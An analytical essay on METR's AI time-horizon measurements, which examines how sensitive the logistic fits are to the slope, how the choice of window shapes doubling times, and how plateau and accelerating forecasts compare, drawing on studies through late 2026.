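p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

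Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1 and a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

The slope also affects the 50% horizon. Suppose the data fix the success rate at some well-measured task length t₀, and let L₀ be the logarithm of the odds of success there. Then

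ln h = ln t₀ + L₀/β

This is the same kind of trade-off as the one between an exponent and its coefficient. The table assumes a success rate of 66% on four-hour tasks. The numbers are invented, but the middle row is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system from February 2026.

| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 17 hours | 48 minutes |
| 0.60 | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
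| 0.80 | 9 hours | 97 minutes |

A weak system fails most tasks of a typical length, so its L₀ is negative, and a shallower curve lowers its 50% horizon instead of raising it.

This pattern explains a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fitting program maximized ten times the log-likelihood, minus β², instead of the log-likelihood alone. The extra term acts as a prior that pulls the slope towards zero, and METR had no good reason to include it. It made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones. Removing it reduced recent values by up to 20%.

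The corrected fit is still sensitive to the slope. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so they flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

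METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because this removes a few long research tasks that it did well on. The human completion times are also noisy. About 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated. METR's tentative correction for this noise would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

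The 80% horizon is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In this model, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss gets an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random tasks, while METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve is closer to the random-task definition, because it pools all tasks of similar length. One of them had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. A likely reason is that Moss counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

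### One slope for all systems

METR also tested whether each system needs its own slope, by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. The predictions improved as METR pulled the slopes closer to their average, and a single slope shared by all systems predicted better than any alternative METR tried. METR's figures imply that sharing one slope lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 and raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 96.

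Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this with 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used two scores for the predicted probabilities and one each for the 50% and 80% horizons. With three ways of weighting the tasks, this made 12 comparisons, and a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes in 11. This shows that estimating 26 separate slopes adds more noise than information, but, as with the shared exponents for optimizers, it does not prove that the slopes are equal.

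Nguyen and Fithian then also relaxed the assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve, that still rises and is shared by all the systems. In a second version, they also let each task have its own difficulty. Both versions had better average scores than the shared-slope model in all 12 comparisons.

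The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The estimates change most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some move outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods give nearly the same estimates.

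The long-run trend remains after these changes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that release dates are not used to fit the horizons. They also estimated each system's ability on a scale that does not use human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own model do.

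If ability improves at a steady rate, the horizon doubles at a steady rate only where the curve from human time to difficulty is straight. It doubles faster where the curve is flatter and more slowly where it is steeper. Nobody has measured the curve for tasks longer than those in the suite, so a future bend in the trend could come from the tasks rather than the AI systems.

### Doubling times and the choice of window

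The second fit is

ln h = a + g·d

where d is the release date. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g. To allow for curvature, an analyst can add a term c·d². If the true trend has such a term and the systems are evenly spaced between dates d₁ and d₂, a straight line fitted to them has slope

g + c·(d₁ + d₂)

which is the true slope at the middle of the window. If growth is speeding up, a later starting date gives a steeper line. A forecaster who uses only recent data has therefore allowed for past curvature without including a term for it, but the forecast assumes that the curvature stops now.

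METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three windows. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take, at each doubling time, to rise from 12 hours (Opus 4.6's horizon) to 167 hours (about a month of full-time work).

| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 | 25 months |
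| 2023 | 130.8 days (107–161) | 2.8 | 16 months |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.1 | 11 months |

The first row combines new estimates with older ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test on the new suite. The starting value of 12 hours includes the March correction, but the doubling times predate it. This mismatch has little effect. If the correction lowered the newest horizon in the 2024 window by 20% and left the oldest unchanged, it would raise the doubling time from 89 days to about 93 and add half a month to the forecast.

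These figures do not follow a single smooth curve. The windows are centred on roughly mid-2022, mid-2024 and the end of 2024. The growth rate, in doublings per year, rises by 0.9 between the first two midpoints and by 1.3 over the next half-year. Constant curvature would have added only about 0.2 in that last interval. A sudden change of pace in 2024 would fit better, though noise may account for part of the difference.

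A sudden change in the trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If so, the most recent period is the worst one to extrapolate from.

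The choice of tasks also affects the apparent curvature. When METR switched to the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Fits to recent data can also depend on very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), only 14 tasks in the earlier suite covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading systems were in 2025.

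Errors that multiply all the human times by the same factor matter less, because they shift every horizon by the same factor and do not change the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, even though counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's more skilled professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

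Fast recent growth also appears outside METR's suite. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) applied METR's method to 50 computational mathematics problems and found that time horizons doubled about every 75 days. But the trend is fitted to only seven systems released within a year, and at most four problems are longer than the best systems' horizons.

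A later measurement tests the windows only weakly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes in the January table. From there, the three doubling times predict horizons of 6.8, 9.4 and 14.9 hours six months later. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, uncertain by a factor of two either way, is compatible with all three. If such measurements can separate two trends only when they differ by a factor of four, it takes about 11 months to distinguish the fastest trend from the slowest and 18 months to distinguish it from the middle one.

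### A trend that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support a plateau as well as they support exponential growth. They use METR's older estimates for 15 leading systems, the last from November 2025. They first fit a single S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. They place that point at 6 June 2025, already in the past when they published.

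Their second model multiplies two contributions:

h = γ₁·b(d)·[1 + γ₂·r(d)]

The function b describes base language models, and r describes the reasoning that developers have trained into systems since late 2024. For systems without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues try sigmoids, exponentials and splines for b and r, and fit each version to the individual task results instead of the horizons. The sigmoid version puts the inflection point of base capability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. They give no uncertainty range for either date.

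The priors on individual parameters in the sigmoid and exponential versions are broad normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10, and several parameters must also be positive. The spline has a tighter prior that keeps neighbouring coefficients close together. The choice of curve shape matters more than any of these priors. A sigmoid always levels off, so fitting one assumes a plateau, and the data only help estimate when it occurs. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that another breakthrough as large as reasoning would keep growth going.

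They compare the models by mean squared error in the horizon itself, apparently in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors are poor evidence against exponential growth. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally in 2019 and 2025. An error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest systems, and a typical error of 5 minutes exceeds the horizon of the earliest ones. The single sigmoid also has an advantage because it is fitted to minimize the error that the table compares. The last row shows how much the fitting criterion matters. The model with two exponentials becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is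 close to zero, so it could not have done worse if both had minimized the same error. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair.

METR's objection to sigmoids, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Early in a sigmoid, h is close to the exponential γ·e^u, where u = δ₁·d + δ₂. At any later date,

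h / (γ·e^u) = 1 / (1 + e^u) = 1 − h/γ

The sigmoid's percentage shortfall from its early exponential is therefore equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. With a ceiling of 120 hours, a system with a 12-hour horizon would be only 10% below the exponential, which is too little to detect when horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. With a ceiling of 24 hours, the shortfall would be 50%. Recent data can therefore rule out a ceiling just above current horizons, but not one ten times higher.

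The single sigmoid implied a ceiling of that first kind, and its forecast has failed. Its inflection falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, whose horizons on the old suite were 94 and 109 minutes. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours. Raising it by 55%, the largest increase for any system when METR changed suites, gives less than six hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, or 8.4 hours with the shared slope, eight months after the supposed inflection.

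The two-sigmoid model is harder to test because it stays close to METR's older exponential until early July 2026. Extending that exponential from the last system in the fit gives a horizon of about six hours at that date. Reasoning still has half its growth to come at its inflection, so under this model the horizon can roughly double afterwards, to 12 or 13 hours, or somewhat more on the new suite. Opus 4.6 was already near that level in February, but the old exponential was also too low, at only about four hours for that month. The early result is therefore stronger evidence against both slow forecasts than for exponential growth in general.

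Moss makes a fairer comparison by fitting four trends to the same task results with the same criterion. In the linear trend, ability rises steadily and the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic and power-law trends grow faster, and the saturating trend levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about 6 points of log-probability, and their average squared errors in predicted success are all about 0.067. Their forecasts beyond the data differ widely, and the saturating trend almost never reaches a one-month horizon. Moss concludes that the choice between them depends mostly on the analyst's prior. Moss's data end with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so results from 2026 systems could narrow the choice, mainly by ruling out low ceilings.

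### A trend that speeds up

Growth faster than exponential is plausible if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual way to model this feedback. If A is a measure of capability, its growth rate is

dA/dt = k·A^r

Growth is exponential when r equals 1, and A becomes infinite at a finite date when r is above 1. Ord cites a 2025 model by Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project as one of the recent attempts to model this kind of growth.

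For time horizons, the same behaviour follows if each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes T days and each later one is 10% shorter, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9·T + 0.81·T + … = 10·T

If r = 1.15 and the first doubling takes 89 days, the horizon would become infinite after about two and a half years. Even a small departure of r from 1 therefore eventually dominates.

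The table starts from a time horizon of 12 hours, which first doubles in 88.6 days. Moss associates the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures Project's automated-coder milestone. The calculation counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 167 hours | Time to 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 13 months | 7.1 years |
| Same length | 11 months | 3.5 years |
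| 5% shorter | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 10% shorter | 10 months | 1.9 years |

The curvature changes the first forecast by about three months and the second by more than five years. Its size is hard to estimate from past data, because over six doublings a straight line fitted to the 10% version would miss the horizon by no more than about 30%, which is much less than the uncertainty of a single measurement.

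In forecasts of this type, the current horizon and, less precisely, the recent doubling time come from the data. The forecaster chooses how quickly the doubling time shortens, what horizon counts as the milestone and what success rate to require. In one of Moss's examples, the forecaster accepts the 125-year milestone and gives equal weight to the quadratic and power-law trends. The average forecast is then June 2030 if the 80% horizon refers to tasks of average difficulty, and April 2031 if it refers to random tasks. The horizons under these two definitions differ by about a factor of ten, but the dates differ by less than a year because the horizon is growing so fast by then.

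Ord shows that the choice of formula for the growth rate also matters greatly. If growth is proportional to A·log A instead of A^r, capability still grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite growth also requires the time for each cycle of improvement to shrink towards zero. In the 10% version, a doubling takes less than three weeks by the time the horizon reaches 125 years. Ord expects such growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle. A forecast based on shrinking doublings therefore needs a lower limit on the doubling time, which cannot be estimated from past horizons.

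The most direct evidence for acceleration comes from a study METR conducted inside Anthropic in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. The study measured progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased systems. METR's published time horizons would not show it because they cover public systems.

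A doubled rate is evidence of faster growth than the older trend, but it does not show that the rate will keep rising. Either a single step to a faster exponential or the start of a curve with ever-shorter doubling times would produce it. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

By contrast, Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short window for judging a growth rate, and these tasks are messy, real work that differs from METR's tasks. The data are therefore a better test of how far benchmark horizons carry over to practical work than of whether the benchmark trend has changed.

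### Measurements above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of those 31 tasks.

With a slope of 0.6, a system with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 51% of 15-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 61%. A success rate measured on 31 tasks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so one test can hardly detect a doubling of the horizon. Repeating the tasks helps little, because the repeats usually give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system either passed every attempt or failed every attempt for 83% of system–task pairs, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. A 32-hour horizon would also be longer than every task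 in the suite, so it would have to be estimated by extending the fitted curve.

The newest results on that suite can therefore rule out a plateau at a few hours, but they can't show whether doubling times are getting shorter. Systems with true horizons of 16 and 32 hours could get the same estimate, and the competing trends diverge by roughly one doubling within six months.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This counts against the plateau that Ge and colleagues expected soon after mid-2026, at least for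 tasks whose answers a program can check. Systems did worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Adding longer tasks removes the immediate ceiling on measurement, but it also changes what the trend measures. The previous change of task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The trend will appear to slow if the new tasks are harder for AI systems than expected from the time people take on them, and to speed up if they are easier. Testing the same AI systems on both suites would separate this effect from a real change in the rate of progress. Timing people on the longest tasks, and plotting difficulty against those times as Nguyen and Fithian recommend, would show whether the straight-line relationship continues beyond 30 hours.
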